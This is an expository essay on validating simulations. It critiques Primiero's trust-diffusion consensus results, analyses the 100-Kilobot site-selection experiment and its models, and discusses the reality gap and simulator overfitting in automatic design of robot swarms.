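Primiero and colleagues also report that the number of steps a run needs grows in proportion to the number of agents, which they write as O(n), the notation for a mathematical bound. Their evidence is a straight line fitted to runs with up to 300 agents. The line fits those runs well enough, but a bound on all network sizes would need a proof from the algorithm. Formal analysis suits this kind of question better than more runs do.

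### Do the results support the lemma?

Primiero and colleagues say the consensus results support Lemma 4. They point to total networks and mostly sceptic networks, both of which reached consensus most often in the runs with trust only.

Total networks are poor evidence for the lemma. All their agents have the same rank, so no message comes from below and one of the two reasons for checking disappears. The paper argues that these networks have the most links and therefore the most routes for a message. But the lemma is about the number of checks, which is what the trust cost measures. Total networks had the fewest checks and the most consensus, while random networks had the most checks and did badly. These results would count against the lemma if it applied across network shapes. It may apply only when the shape stays the same, but then total networks cannot support it either.

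Networks made up mostly of sceptics provide better evidence. In the larger scale-free networks where agents could only trust, more sceptics meant more checks and more consensus, as the lemma suggests. However, these runs test only half of the lemma, because agents that cannot distrust never produce the refusals that are supposed to hold a message back.

The runs with distrust test both halves of the lemma, and the results contradict it. Balanced networks reached consensus most often and mostly sceptic networks least often. By the lemma, the mostly sceptic networks should have reached it most often. They have more agents that check, and they should also have fewer refusals, because distrust rises with the share of lazy agents. The paper reports the low consensus of these networks but claims support for the lemma without discussing it.

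Chance may explain part of the conflict, since so few runs with distrust reached consensus. If three of 60 runs did so and attitudes made no difference, all three would still fall in the same group of 30 about one time in four. The pattern over several network sizes is stronger evidence, but confirming it would take far more runs.

A more interesting possibility is that the lemma does not apply to a contest between two messages. Sceptics with no information pass on whatever reaches them first. A network full of them will spread both seeds' messages faithfully and may end up with two solid camps. Both messages would then have gained from extra checks without either winning. If this is right, the conflict does not refute the lemma, but the runs with trust only don't support it either, because they also had two competing messages. The programmers could investigate this by counting the checks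 of each message separately.

Primiero's later paper lets a designer treat results that conflict with the logic as properties of the program outside the logic's scope. That is reasonable if the designer states the scope before the runs. Otherwise, every result that agrees with the lemma counts as support for it, but no result that disagrees counts against it.

Comparing the costs with the logic works better. A companion lemma implies that, for a fixed number of sceptics, differences in trust cost come from checks on messages from below. Total networks have no such checks, and they had the lowest trust cost. The result is modest because the program adds to the cost whenever it carries out a check. Still, if total networks had shown the highest trust cost, the programmers would have had good reason to look for a bug.

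### From scale-free graphs to social networks

Primiero and colleagues also apply their results to networks that nobody designed. They write that most interesting real-world networks are scale-free, and that this type is therefore enough to model how trust and information spread in them. Valente and Primiero relate the study to the Brexit referendum, American presidential elections and fake news.

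The study contains no measurements of a real social network, so it can't show whether such networks are scale-free. It also doesn't clearly distinguish scale-free networks from small-world ones. The works it cites for scale-free networks are about small-world networks, and the blog post calls the simulated networks "small-world" while describing the growth rule for scale-free ones. The difference can affect a simulation's results. In Rahmandad and Sterman's model, for instance, the epidemic peaked much later on the small-world network than on the scale-free one.

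Matching the pattern of links perfectly would not be enough, because the results also depend on how the agents behave, and the study gives no evidence that people who don't check a message tend to repeat its opposite. The limit of 300 agents is another problem, because the results varied with network size. Sceptics had an advantage only in the larger networks, and consensus with distrust generally became rarer as networks grew. These findings weaken the paper's defence of the limit, which is that many properties of a network depend much more on its structure than on its size.

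This step would break the rule in Primiero's minimal account against generalising beyond the model. Nobody designs voters' behaviour, so a claim about voters needs validation in the standard sense, such as comparing the simulated spread of a message with records of how people shared a real one.

Some later work goes a little way towards this. *A logic for biassed information diffusion by paranoid agents in social networks* (Prandi and Primiero, 2022) extended the logic to model conspiracy theorists as agents that distrust everything an authority tells them. *Effects of misinformation diffusion during a pandemic*, which uses the same family of logics, cites psychological research that links belief in conspiracy theories with low trust in institutions. Such research gives a reason for the rule that the agents follow, but it does not show that the resulting pattern of spread resembles a real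 one.

The results apply more directly to networks of machines, such as the company computers in the example, because an engineer can make every machine a sceptic and choose how to link them. But consensus may be the wrong goal even there, because the model does not specify whether the update is safe. A run in which every computer accepts a false message therefore counts as a success. Distrust made agreement rarer, but nobody can tell from these runs whether it also protected the network from agreeing on something false. To find out, the designers would have to mark one of the two messages as true and count how often every computer accepts it.

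## One hundred Kilobots choosing between two sites

Primiero's robotics example is a swarm without a leader. The robots follow local rules, exploring and exchanging messages until one of them can establish whether their surroundings have some property, such as whether a building has a gas leak. That robot then starts a collective action. The example comes from a 2017 technical report by Battistelli and Primiero, who treated the problem in a logic where robots hold beliefs of different strengths at different times. The logic has rules for pooling these beliefs and acting on them.

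In the logic, a statement holds from the point in a derivation where it becomes provable, and that line stays in the proof. A simulated robot instead stores the beliefs it has computed in a table in memory. The table can fill up or lose an entry, so the robot may lose a belief that is still established in the logic.

The logic and the program also treat time differently. The logic attaches an index to each statement, which gives the order of events but not how long they take. The program records when the swarm starts acting, when it reaches a set threshold, when it reacts and when it finishes, so designers can compare durations under different thresholds. Primiero concludes that the simulation gives a better and more reliable analysis of time than the logic does. It does give more detail, but the durations are in simulated time, so they depend on how long the programmer assumed each action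 takes. Designers would need real robots to check those assumptions.

In *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016) built a swarm that makes a similar kind of decision and measured how long it took. A Kilobot is a simple robot, 3.3 cm across, that moves by vibrating, at up to 1 cm per second, and exchanges infrared messages with others up to about 20 cm away. The swarm had to settle on the better of two sites, a and b, without any robot comparing them.

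### Four states and a vote

Each robot stores a preference for one of the two sites, called its "opinion". It is always in one of four states: exploring a, exploring b, advertising a or advertising b. An exploring robot travels to the site it prefers, obtains a measure of the site's quality and returns to a central area, the nest. It then advertises the site by wandering around the nest and broadcasting its opinion. Just before it leaves again, it collects the opinions of neighbours that are also advertising, adds its own and adopts the majority opinion. If there is a tie, it keeps its own.

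Suppose a robot that prefers b receives the votes a, a, b and a from four neighbours. With its own vote, the count is three to two for a, so it switches and explores a next. If it had received a, a, b and b, its own vote would have made the count three to two for b, and it would have gone back to b.

A site's quality affects only how long robots advertise it. A robot advertises for an average of ρg minutes, where ρ is the quality it has measured, on a scale up to 1, and g is a time set by the designer. Valentini and colleagues loosely based this rule on honeybees, whose scouts dance longer for better nest sites. In their experiment, g was about 8.4 minutes, site a had quality 1 and site b had quality 0.5, so robots advertised a for about 8.4 minutes on average and b for about 4.2. Exploring took about 6.1 minutes for either site. A robot that stayed with a would therefore spend 58% of its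 time advertising, and one that stayed with b would spend 41%. In an evenly divided swarm, a would receive about 59% of the advertising.

The shorter advertising time also makes supporters of b reconsider sooner, after about 10 minutes instead of 14. The better site thus has two advantages, because robots receive messages about it more often and its supporters reconsider less often. Each robot needs to measure only the quality of its own site, and errors in single measurements tend to average out over the swarm.

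The size of the voting group, G, determines how strongly a vote amplifies the current majority. If 60% of the advertising is for a and G is 5, a supporter of b switches when at least three of its four neighbours prefer a. The probability of this is

4 × 0.6³ × 0.4 + 0.6⁴ = 0.48

A supporter of site a switches to b with probability 0.18. In groups of nine, a supporter of b switches with probability 0.59 and a supporter of a with probability 0.17. Robots therefore move to site a faster in the larger groups, but they would also move to b faster if b were ahead.

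### Twenty runs of ninety minutes

The arena measured 100 by 190 cm, with the nest in the middle and a site at either end. Valentini and colleagues put a lamp beyond site a, so that robots could find a by moving towards the light and b by moving away from it. Five more Kilobots, upside down under the transparent floor at each border, broadcast the site's name and quality, so the robots did not have to judge the sites for themselves. The experiment tested the collective decision under real motion and communication, but not with the noisy measurements that the design is meant to handle.

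All 100 robots started in the nest, with 50 favouring each site. Valentini and colleagues limited the voting group to 5 robots in ten runs and to 25 in another ten. Robots seldom had as many as 24 neighbours within reach, so the higher limit had practically no effect. The researchers measured the average group sizes in additional runs.

| | Limit of 5 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10 | 10 |
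| Average voting group | 4.4 | 8.6 |
| Time to 90% agreement on a (95% confidence) | 66 to 80 minutes | 55 to 69 minutes |
| Preference of a large majority after 90 minutes | a in every run | a in every run |

The times come from a statistical model fitted to the runs. Larger groups were faster, but the evidence is moderate because the two intervals overlap slightly and the test for a difference in the rate of growth gave a p-value of 0.047.

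The swarm almost never became unanimous. On average 0.7 robots per run broke down because of flat batteries, stuck motors or short circuits after collisions. Others had such poorly calibrated motors that they could not reach the places where they might have changed their opinion. The remaining robots still settled on the better site, which is good evidence that the rule tolerates a few faulty members.

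The runs provide hardly any evidence about how group size affects accuracy, since all twenty ended correctly. A swarm that chose the wrong site one time in seven would still choose correctly twenty times in a row about one time in twenty. Comparing the two sizes would have required conditions that made errors more likely, such as fewer initial supporters of a or nearly equal sites. But twenty runs already took 30 hours of robot time, so Valentini and colleagues used mathematical models to study other conditions.

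### Equations for an endless swarm

Their differential equations follow the share of robots in each of the four states. Let dₐ and d_b be the shares advertising each site, and eₐ and e_b the shares exploring them. If σ is the rate at which explorers return, the equations for site a are

rate of change of dₐ = σeₐ − dₐ/(ρₐg)

rate of change of eₐ = pₐₐdₐ/(ρₐg) + p_bₐd_b/(ρ_bg) − σeₐ

Here pₐₐ is the probability that a supporter of a keeps its opinion after a vote, and p_bₐ is the probability that a supporter of b switches to a. The equations for b have the same form. The full set of equations describes an infinitely large swarm in which every voting group has the same size and every robot knows the true quality of its site from the start. It also assumes the swarm is well mixed, so a robot meets supporters of a site in proportion to the site's share of the advertising. The mean-field equations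 for epidemics use the same averaging step.

Valentini and colleagues found three equilibria. Agreement on a and agreement on b are both stable, so a swarm close to either will move the rest of the way. The third is a deadlock in which both opinions persist, and it is unstable. It occurs when equal numbers of robots switch in each direction. For groups of three, with p as a's share of the advertising, this means that

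(1 − p)² × p/ρₐ = p² × (1 − p)/ρ_b

which gives p = ρ_b/(ρₐ + ρ_b). If b is half as good as a, the deadlock is at one-third. Their printed formula for the deadlock agrees with this result for groups of three. For other sizes, the same balance gives different values:

| Size of voting group | a's share of advertising at deadlock, b half as good | The same, b 90% as good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47% |
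| 4 | 41% | 49% |
| 5 | 38% | 48% |
| 9 | 42% | 49% |

Roughly speaking, a swarm with more advertising for a than this will choose a, and one with less will choose b. The exact border also depends on how many robots are away exploring. In larger groups the better site needs a larger share to win, so the swarm can recover from fewer bad starts. Valentini and colleagues call larger groups less accurate in this sense. When the sites are nearly equal, even small groups are not very accurate by this measure, so accuracy can fall less as groups grow.

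Groups with an even number of robots do worse than groups with one robot more or fewer. In a group of four, a robot switches only if all three neighbours disagree with it, because if only two disagree, the vote is tied. This favours the site that is already ahead more than in groups of three, where both neighbours must disagree, or groups of five, where three of the four must.

According to the equations, larger groups also decide faster from most starting points, with diminishing returns. Going from five to nine robots saves about twice as much time as going from nine to seventeen. A designer can therefore trade accuracy for speed by changing one number in the program or by packing the robots more or less densely.

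### Three times too fast

When Valentini and colleagues compared the equations with the robots, the curves had the right shape but rose much too early. The fit became good once they converted the model's time t into robot time with the formula

t′ = 3t + g

By this formula, a stage that the equations reach after 20 minutes takes the robots about 68.

The delay g arises because the robots began with an estimate of 1 for both sites and so at first advertised both for equally long. They had to finish this round of advertising, which took g minutes on average, before they could go and learn the true qualities. In the equations, the robots know these qualities from the beginning.

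The factor of 3 is harder to explain. Valentini and colleagues conjecture that the robots got in one another's way and so did not mix as well as the equations assume. They chose the factor by hand to fit the runs, so matching the runs' decision times does not count as a successful prediction. The agreement in shape is better evidence because the same conversion worked for both group sizes and the researchers had measured the group sizes and exploration time directly.

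They expected other tasks to need a different factor. If robots advertised too briefly to mix, robots with the same opinion might cluster and the swarm might never agree, even though the equations would still predict a decision. They had chosen g after trying 300, 400 and 500 seconds and judging by eye how well the robots mixed.

*Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm* (March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues, 2023) gives some support to the conjecture about mixing. The study used a different decision rule, also based on honeybees, and up to 35 Kilobots that could communicate over 7 cm. The strength of the consensus depended on how crowded the robots were and how they moved, since both affect whether information can travel beyond a robot's immediate neighbours. The experiments show that mixing cannot be assumed in such robots, though they do not explain why the factor was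 3 in the larger swarm.

### One event at a time

A swarm of 100 is small enough for chance to matter, but the differential equations leave it out. Valentini and colleagues therefore built a second model that counts whole robots. They treated a robot's change of state like a chemical reaction with a certain rate, and simulated the sequence of changes with the Gillespie algorithm, a standard method for reactions among small numbers of molecules.

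The algorithm repeats a short cycle. Suppose 50 robots are advertising a and 50 are advertising b. Each supporter of a finishes advertising at a rate of 1/8.4 per minute, and each supporter of b at a rate of 1/4.2. Together they produce about 17.9 events per minute, so the computer draws a random waiting time averaging 3.4 seconds. It then draws which event occurs, and two times out of three a supporter of b finishes. If G is 5, the computer draws four neighbours from the other 99 robots for the vote, and the supporter of b switches to a with a probability of 31.6%. The computer then updates the counts and recalculates the rates for the next cycle.

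For an infinite swarm, the switching probability would be 31.3%, which is almost the same. The more important difference is that each simulated robot either switches or doesn't, so two runs from the same start can take different paths. Near the deadlock, this changes the result completely. In the equations, a sharp border separates starts that lead to a from starts that lead to b, and a swarm exactly on it would stay divided forever. In the stochastic model, chance soon pushes the swarm off the border, and the probability of choosing a rises smoothly with the initial number of its supporters. The average time to agreement is also shorter than in the equations from almost every start.

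The stochastic model needed the same conversion of time as the equations. After the conversion, it closely matched both the robots' progress and the variation between runs, which was greatest in the middle of a run. The researchers had not adjusted the model to reproduce this variation, so the match is a stronger test than the fit of the average curve. They report no statistically significant difference between the robots and either model, but with only twenty robot runs, the test could have missed a real difference.

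Neither model includes broken robots. A simulated swarm always ends in complete agreement, which the physical one almost never reached.

Valentini and colleagues could run the stochastic model 25,000 times for each combination of group size and starting position. These runs confirmed that larger groups decide faster but less accurately. They also used the model to compare the majority rule with the voter model, an older rule in which a robot copies one random neighbour. The majority rule was almost twice as fast when site b was half as good as site a, and up to 20 times as fast when the sites were nearly equal. The voter model was generally more accurate if fewer than half the robots initially preferred site a.

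In simulations under the conditions of the robot experiment, the majority rule was 1.89 times as fast as the voter model and equally accurate. This speed is useful for robots with small batteries, but Valentini and colleagues did not run the voter model in the robot arena, where imperfect mixing might slow the two rules by different factors.

Later theory makes it easier to see why paying attention to more neighbours can reduce accuracy. Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2023), in *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making*, joined the two rules in a single equation with a variable error, α, in how agents pool opinions. At α = 0 an agent always follows the majority, and at α = 1 it behaves as in the voter model. If Q is the quality of the worse option divided by that of the better one, a well-mixed swarm behaves as follows:

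- If α is less than Q, it can settle on either option, depending on the start.
- If α is between Q and 1/Q, it settles on the better option from any start that includes some support for it.
- If α is greater than 1/Q, it stays divided.

Some error helps because it weakens the influence of an early majority and gives the better option time to gain from its extra advertising. With too much error, the extra advertising also loses its effect. Reina and colleagues also found that groups with fewer connections decide more slowly but more accurately.

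### What the agreement between models is worth

The equations and the stochastic model agree about group size, but they are not independent, because both use the same four states and voting rule and assume good mixing. As the swarm grows, the stochastic model's results must approach those of the equations, so disagreement in a very large swarm would point to a mistake in the algebra or the code. Agreement is a good check on both, but it cannot show that real robots mix well. Only comparison with the real robots showed that both models were too fast, by the same factor.

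The models and the physical runs both indicate that larger groups decide faster, but only the models support the other half of the trade-off, that larger groups are less accurate, because the robots made no wrong decisions to compare. The models matched the robots' progress over time, which makes the claim about accuracy more credible. But that match was for an even start with one site twice as good as the other, and the claim matters most for less favourable starts.

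The order of work also differs from Primiero's account, in which a formal model can set the standard before any system exists. Valentini and colleagues developed their models partly to understand what the robots had done. They took two of the parameters from the robots and then checked the models' results against the robots' behaviour. This is validation in the standard sense, and it was possible because the robots already existed. An engineer could then use the models in design to choose a group size for conditions that nobody had tried.

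The equilibria could also help with the problem that Battistelli and Primiero posed, of when a swarm should act. The Kilobots could not tell when they had reached agreement, and Valentini and colleagues suggest that the equilibria could help designers set a threshold for detecting it. In a swarm that agrees on a, 58% of the robots should be advertising at any moment and the rest exploring, so a robot in the nest should not wait to hear from all 99 others. An equation thus gives designers a starting point for the threshold, which in Primiero's example they set arbitrarily and adjust by running the simulation.

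*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) uses the same combination of equations, Gillespie simulations and robots, but with a more realistic sensing task in which the robots judge coloured floor tiles from very noisy samples. The basic equations reproduced only the general pattern of the detailed robot simulations. Equations that included the robots' alternation between exploring and advertising matched the simulations closely, and 24 experiments with 50 physical Kilobots followed the predicted trends.

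They also dropped the earlier models' shared assumption that every message reflects the opinion of an ordinary member of the swarm. Some robots may never change their opinion, some may act on what they sense for themselves, and an attacker may alter messages. Zakir and colleagues found that all three have the same mathematical effect on the swarm's average behaviour. When one option was 92% as good as the other, robots that copied a random neighbour reached a stable majority only if these influences caused no more than about 5% of their updates. Under a rule called cross-inhibition, a robot that hears a conflicting opinion first becomes undecided. Swarms using this rule reached clear majorities under much stronger interference, though sometimes for the worse option. The voter model's accuracy therefore depends heavily on an assumption that models can share without anyone noticing.

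*Swarm Attack* (Primiero, Tuci and colleagues, 2018) had studied altered messages only in simulation. Malicious agents hindered agreement on the majority opinion, and a defence that adjusts how readily agents change their information was highly efficient under several conditions. Because the study had no physical swarm to time, it could not have revealed a slowdown like the threefold one among the Kilobots.

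## Robot swarms that perform worse outside the simulator

People wrote the voting rule for the Kilobots, but in automatic offline design a computer writes the robots' rules. An engineer specifies a mission, a score that measures success, and what the robots can sense and do. An optimiser then generates control programs, tries each one in a simulated swarm, varies the better ones and repeats. The engineer loads the winning program onto real robots. *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, a manifesto for this approach, rules out both human intervention for the individual mission and testing in the target environment during the design, so the program is chosen entirely on the basis of simulation.

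The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the physical world in which the robots must work. It usually lowers performance, and some programs lose much more than others. An equal drop would do little harm to the design process, because the best program in simulation would still be the best on the robots. Ligot and Birattari (2018) point out in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* that unequal drops can produce a rank inversion, in which program A beats program B in simulation but loses to it on the robots, so the optimiser picks the wrong program.

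### Five missions for twenty robots

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, measured the gap with 20 e-pucks, wheeled robots 7 cm across, in a walled arena of 4.91 square metres. They set five missions:

| Mission | What the robots must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather on either of two black areas | Time that robots spend in the area with the majority |
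| Homing | Gather on one black area | Robots there after 120 seconds |
| Foraging | Travel between black "food" areas and a white nest | Round trips in 180 seconds |
| Shelter | Gather in a space with walls on three sides | Time that robots spend inside |
| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south | Correct passages minus wrong ones in 120 seconds |

Nine of the methods they compared evolve neural networks that turn sensor readings into wheel speeds. The simplest, EvoStick, starts with 100 random networks, then repeatedly keeps the best 20 and replaces the rest with random variations of those 20. Each network has 25 inputs and two outputs, so the method has 50 numbers to adjust. The other eight use more sophisticated algorithms, some of which also change the structure of the network.

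Hasselmann and colleagues included two further methods for comparison. Chocolate builds a control program from six ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards a light or away from neighbours, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black floor. People wrote these parts once, with no particular mission in mind. RandomWalk involves no optimisation, and its robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle, turn for a random time and drive on.

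Each design method ran ten times on each mission, using up to 200,000 simulation runs each time. The nine evolutionary methods produced 450 networks in total. All the methods used the same simulator, which already included random noise and varied starting positions, the standard precautions against the reality gap.

In simulation, all nine evolutionary methods did significantly better than RandomWalk and about as well as Chocolate, or in some cases better. Many of the simulated scores were higher than any real swarm achieved on the same mission. On the robots, the networks did only marginally better than RandomWalk and significantly worse than Chocolate, and the differences among the nine methods disappeared. Chocolate's scores fell too, but much less. In a similar experiment on two missions, EvoStick's programs lost 81% of their simulated score on average when run on real robots, and Chocolate's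 lost 29% (Ligot and Birattari, 2022, *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*).

The robots' tracks suggest some physical causes. Simulated robots slide past each other and along the walls, but real ones get stuck and form clumps. Simulated robots are also identical, while real ones differ slightly in their sensors and motors, so a movement that is orderly in the simulator becomes disorderly on real robots. Both problems get worse when the robots crowd together.

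RandomWalk scored about the same in simulation and on the robots. Hasselmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulator is reasonably faithful and that the losses come from optimising programs inside it. This is only partly convincing, because a random walk uses no light, floor or neighbour readings and doesn't draw robots into the crowds where the simulator is least accurate. Chocolate is better evidence, because its programs can use all of these sensors and still behaved similarly on the robots.

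### A gap between two simulators

In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari used only simulations to challenge a common explanation among roboticists, that swarms perform worse outside the simulator because reality is more complex than any simulation. They designed programs in one simulator and tested them in a second one, which they called a pseudo-reality.

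The two simulators, A and B, differ only in how much noise they add. In B, the noise on the wheels is three times as strong, the noise on the light sensors is 18 times as strong, and a robot fails to locate a neighbour 90% of the time instead of 85%. Ligot and Birattari found B by trial and error, looking for a simulator that would reproduce an earlier result in which EvoStick beat a predecessor of Chocolate in simulation but lost to it on real robots. When they moved programs from A to B, they saw both the drop in performance and the rank inversion. They then repeated the test with many simulators drawn at random from a range of noise levels, and the effects remained.

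B is no more complex than A, since it has the same parts and the same equations, but it may well be harder for a robot that steers by light. The same concern applies when simulators are drawn at random. The noise setting for the light sensors is 0.05 in A and is drawn from a range of 0 to 1.5, so about 97% of the draws are noisier than A. These experiments show that a gap doesn't require extra complexity, but they don't establish how much of the drop comes from extra difficulty.

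### Learning the simulator instead of the task

Ligot and Birattari think the gap is mainly a failure to generalise. Ligot's doctoral thesis (2023) compares it to overfitting in machine learning, where a program fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data. An optimiser rewards any behaviour that raises the score in its simulator. Some of these behaviours would work anywhere, but others, such as sliding along a wall, depend on the simulator's peculiarities.

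An invented example shows how this can happen even when the worlds are equally difficult. Suppose a program's score in a world is its general ability plus a bonus or penalty that depends on that world's peculiarities. The bonuses vary randomly across programs, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, and a program's bonuses in different worlds are independent. A wide search compares 1,000 programs, all with a general ability of 50. A narrow search compares only ten programs, but people assembled them from sensible parts, so their ability is 60. Each search selects the program with the highest score in the first simulator. The largest bonus is about 32 points on average among 1,000 programs and about 15 among ten.

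| | Winner's score in the first simulator | The same program's score in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Wide search (1,000 programs) | 82 | 50 |
| Narrow search (10 programs) | 75 | 60 |

The wide search wins in the first simulator and loses in the second. Swapping the two simulators would give the same result, so neither is harder than the other. In the real world, the two programs would again score 50 and 60 on average. The second simulator therefore predicts their real scores better than the first does, not because it resembles reality more closely, but because nobody used it to choose the programs.

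### Predicting the scores of 1,021 programs

Ligot and Birattari tested this idea in 2022 on data from seven earlier studies. They had the real-robot scores of 1,021 control programs, which 18 design methods had produced for 45 missions. For each program, they compared the real score with the score in the design simulator, in B, and in a simulator drawn at random from the range. They measured the error as

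((predicted score − real score) / real score)²

An error of 1 means the prediction is off by as much as the real score, for example, a prediction of 40 objects when the robots collect 20. The table also gives the square root of the median error, which is easier to interpret.

| | Design simulator | Simulator B | Random simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| The same, as a share of the real score | 100% | 51% | 64% |
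| Picks the better of two programs | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| The same, for programs from different families of methods | 51% | 67% | 60% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the neural networks. The median error in predicting their scores was almost 26 in the design simulator, equivalent to predicting about six times the real score, and 1 in simulator B. For programs that people wrote or that modular methods like Chocolate assembled, all three simulators predicted scores about equally well, with median errors of 0.1 or less. One would expect this if the networks had exploited the design simulator and the other programs had not.

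The pseudo-realities were much less useful for choosing between programs than for showing that a score was inflated. Picking the better of two programs 54% of the time is barely better than chance, and when both programs came from the same family, all three simulators were right less than half the time. Ligot and Birattari report that the overall differences are statistically significant over 43,520 pairs. But each program appears in about 85 pairs on average, so the pairs provide less information than the same number of independent pairs would.

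B might have predicted better because it modelled the robots more accurately. If so, programs designed in B should lose less of their simulated score on real robots than programs designed in A. Ligot and Birattari tested this by designing 80 new programs, some in each simulator, and running them on 20 e-pucks. EvoStick's programs lost 86% of their simulated score when designed in B and 81% when designed in A. Chocolate's lost 25% and 29% respectively. These differences are well within the margins of error. B had predicted better when it wasn't used for design, and it lost that advantage once the optimiser could exploit it. This is the best evidence for the generalisation reading, though it comes from only two methods and two missions.

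A change of robot can have the same effect as a change of simulator. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2023) used two design methods, EvoStick and Chocolate, to produce programs for e-pucks and for Mercators, which are about three times as large but have equivalent sensors and motors. In simulation, EvoStick's programs performed better than Chocolate's on the robot they were designed for, but worse after the two robots swapped programs. Chocolate's programs also transferred better between the physical robots. The abstract of the journal version, *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2024), recommends rerunning a transferable design method for the new robot instead of moving the finished program.

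Accuracy still matters, since better modelling of friction would probably have helped with the clumping. But Hasselmann and colleagues warn that corrections based on the failures of particular programs may not carry over to other methods and missions. The review *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* adds that highly detailed simulation of thousands of robots would take more computing power than anyone can reasonably provide. Restricting what the optimiser may produce, as Chocolate does, takes less computing power, but it also excludes any good program that cannot be built from the ready-made parts.

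### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

In recent experiments, swarms mostly show the same general behaviour on real robots as in simulation, but their scores change. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) reports a high rate of success in reproducing simulated behaviours on small wheeled robots. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), robots learned from demonstrations, and nearly all the behaviours were recognisable in reality. The real robots ran collision-prevention software that the simulator lacked. It made them slow down or stop farther apart, which disrupted some missions, but they did better than in simulation on a mission that required a controlled speed.

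Collision avoidance also wasted time in *Experimental Setup and Software Pipeline to Evaluate Optimization based Autonomous Multi-Robot Search* (2025). The robots kept heading for similar places and had to get out of each other's way, so the developers changed the rule that was meant to keep them apart. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports simulations of 8 to 48 e-puck robots but experiments with only eight real ones, so any claim about the larger swarms still depends on simulation. The real robots faced changing light, uneven friction and communication delays.

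For single robots, some simulators now rank control programs, known as policies, very well. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a video model that generates what a robot's cameras would see. It ranked eight policies accurately, although its predicted success rates were too low. *RoboWorld* (2026), also with eight policies, reports a rank correlation of 0.970 with real trials. Swapping just two neighbouring policies in a perfect ranking would give 0.976. These simulators are used to evaluate policies, and if nobody also used them to optimise those policies, they had the same advantage as a pseudo-reality.

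Rank inversions still occur. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies in nine combinations of scene and task, and the simulator picked the better one in eight. In the ninth, the policies succeeded in 40% and 35% of real trials, but in 37.5% and 73.75% of simulated ones. A measure described in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) weights each inversion by the difference in the policies' real performance, so it would treat this one as minor because choosing the wrong policy lowers the real success rate by only five percentage points. That is reasonable for someone who only has to choose between the policies, but the measure doesn't show that the simulator more than doubled one policy's success rate.

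*AnyRank* (2026), by contrast, found that existing simulators and video models predict real performance only weakly when the starting conditions are many and varied. In one comparison, the overall correlation was high only because one policy performed very differently from the others. The simulated results did not strongly indicate how the remaining policies ranked. The difference from *RoboWorld* may come from the choice of policies or the number of trials, since *RoboWorld* found that the correlation improved with more trials.

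The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) still treats the gap as an important and very complex problem. *Towards applied swarm robotics*, a review of what keeps swarms out of practical use, recommends that researchers systematically check simulation results on real robots, or at least in a pseudo-reality.

### What a simulation of an unbuilt robot represents

An engineer can use a simulation to test a prediction about how a robot will behave under certain conditions, or to test whether some mechanism could produce the behaviour that the mission requires. Philosophers of robotics have argued that designing new robots involves the second kind of test. Since there is no robot to observe, the engineer compares the simulation run with the specification. Any prediction is then about how a robot would behave if somebody built one to this design.

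The evolved networks met this standard. They made a simulated swarm forage, and their later failure on the robots doesn't refute that a network can do so. But the engineer wanted a mechanism that works in the arena, and a program that depends on slippery walls doesn't. A test of a mechanism therefore also depends on how well the simulator represents the surroundings. A poorly simulated floor can also make a good design fail in the simulator, and an engineer may then reject it.

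Several designs usually pass the test. This seemed harmless with the traffic lights, where an engineer could take the cheaper of two rules that both worked, but it is riskier when rank inversion can occur. Chocolate and the evolved networks did about equally well in simulation, yet an engineer who treated them as interchangeable could have ended up with a swarm that barely beat a random walk outside the simulator.

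A model of an unbuilt robot has no existing object to be true or false of, which philosophers of engineering call the problem of the non-existing artefact. Plausibly, the simulation represents a design, a description of sensors, motors and control that somebody may later build. When a robot doesn't match its design, the engineer can correct either one, by modelling the differences between motors or by buying more uniform motors, whereas a mismatch between the orbit program and the Earth can only be an error in the program. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes work in both directions. The designers measured real robots to build the simulator, deliberately made the simulated robots less capable than the real ones, and allowed for changes to both after each round of tests.

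The control program is a special case because the simulator runs the program itself. Hasselmann and colleagues loaded their programs onto the e-pucks without modification, apart from automatically compiling them for the robots' processors. The simulator had therefore run the same programs as the robots, but with simulated wheels, walls and neighbours. The e-puck also already existed, and the modellers had used measurements of its sensors and motors. However, no swarm of e-pucks had yet run the programs. For a robot with an entirely new body, designers would have less to measure and less idea of how large the gap might be.

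### Control of the model and control of the robots

These results challenge Primiero's minimal account, in which controllability replaces confirmation. An optimiser has a great deal of control over a simulation. It changes the parameters, measures the effect on the score and steers the swarm towards the result the engineer asked for. EvoStick did this successfully, but then lost four-fifths of its score on the robots. Chocolate, which has less freedom to change the program, lost less. An engineer can therefore control the model without controlling the artefact, and in a wide search, optimising the model's score further can make it a worse guide to how the artefact will perform.

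Primiero could reply that, on this account, a designer learns only about the model from a run and should not generalise beyond it. The reply is consistent, and the robot experiments don't contradict it. Hasselmann and colleagues' simulations were usable, and the networks did forage well in the simulator.

But the engineer still has to decide which program to load onto the robots, and a claim limited to the model can't justify that decision without a further reason to think the result will carry over. Fitness for purpose, as Primiero defines it, doesn't supply that reason, because it doesn't require a program to work in the physical arena. Once the robots exist, they can serve as the target for ordinary validation, as the Kilobots did, so there is no longer a good reason to accept a weaker standard.

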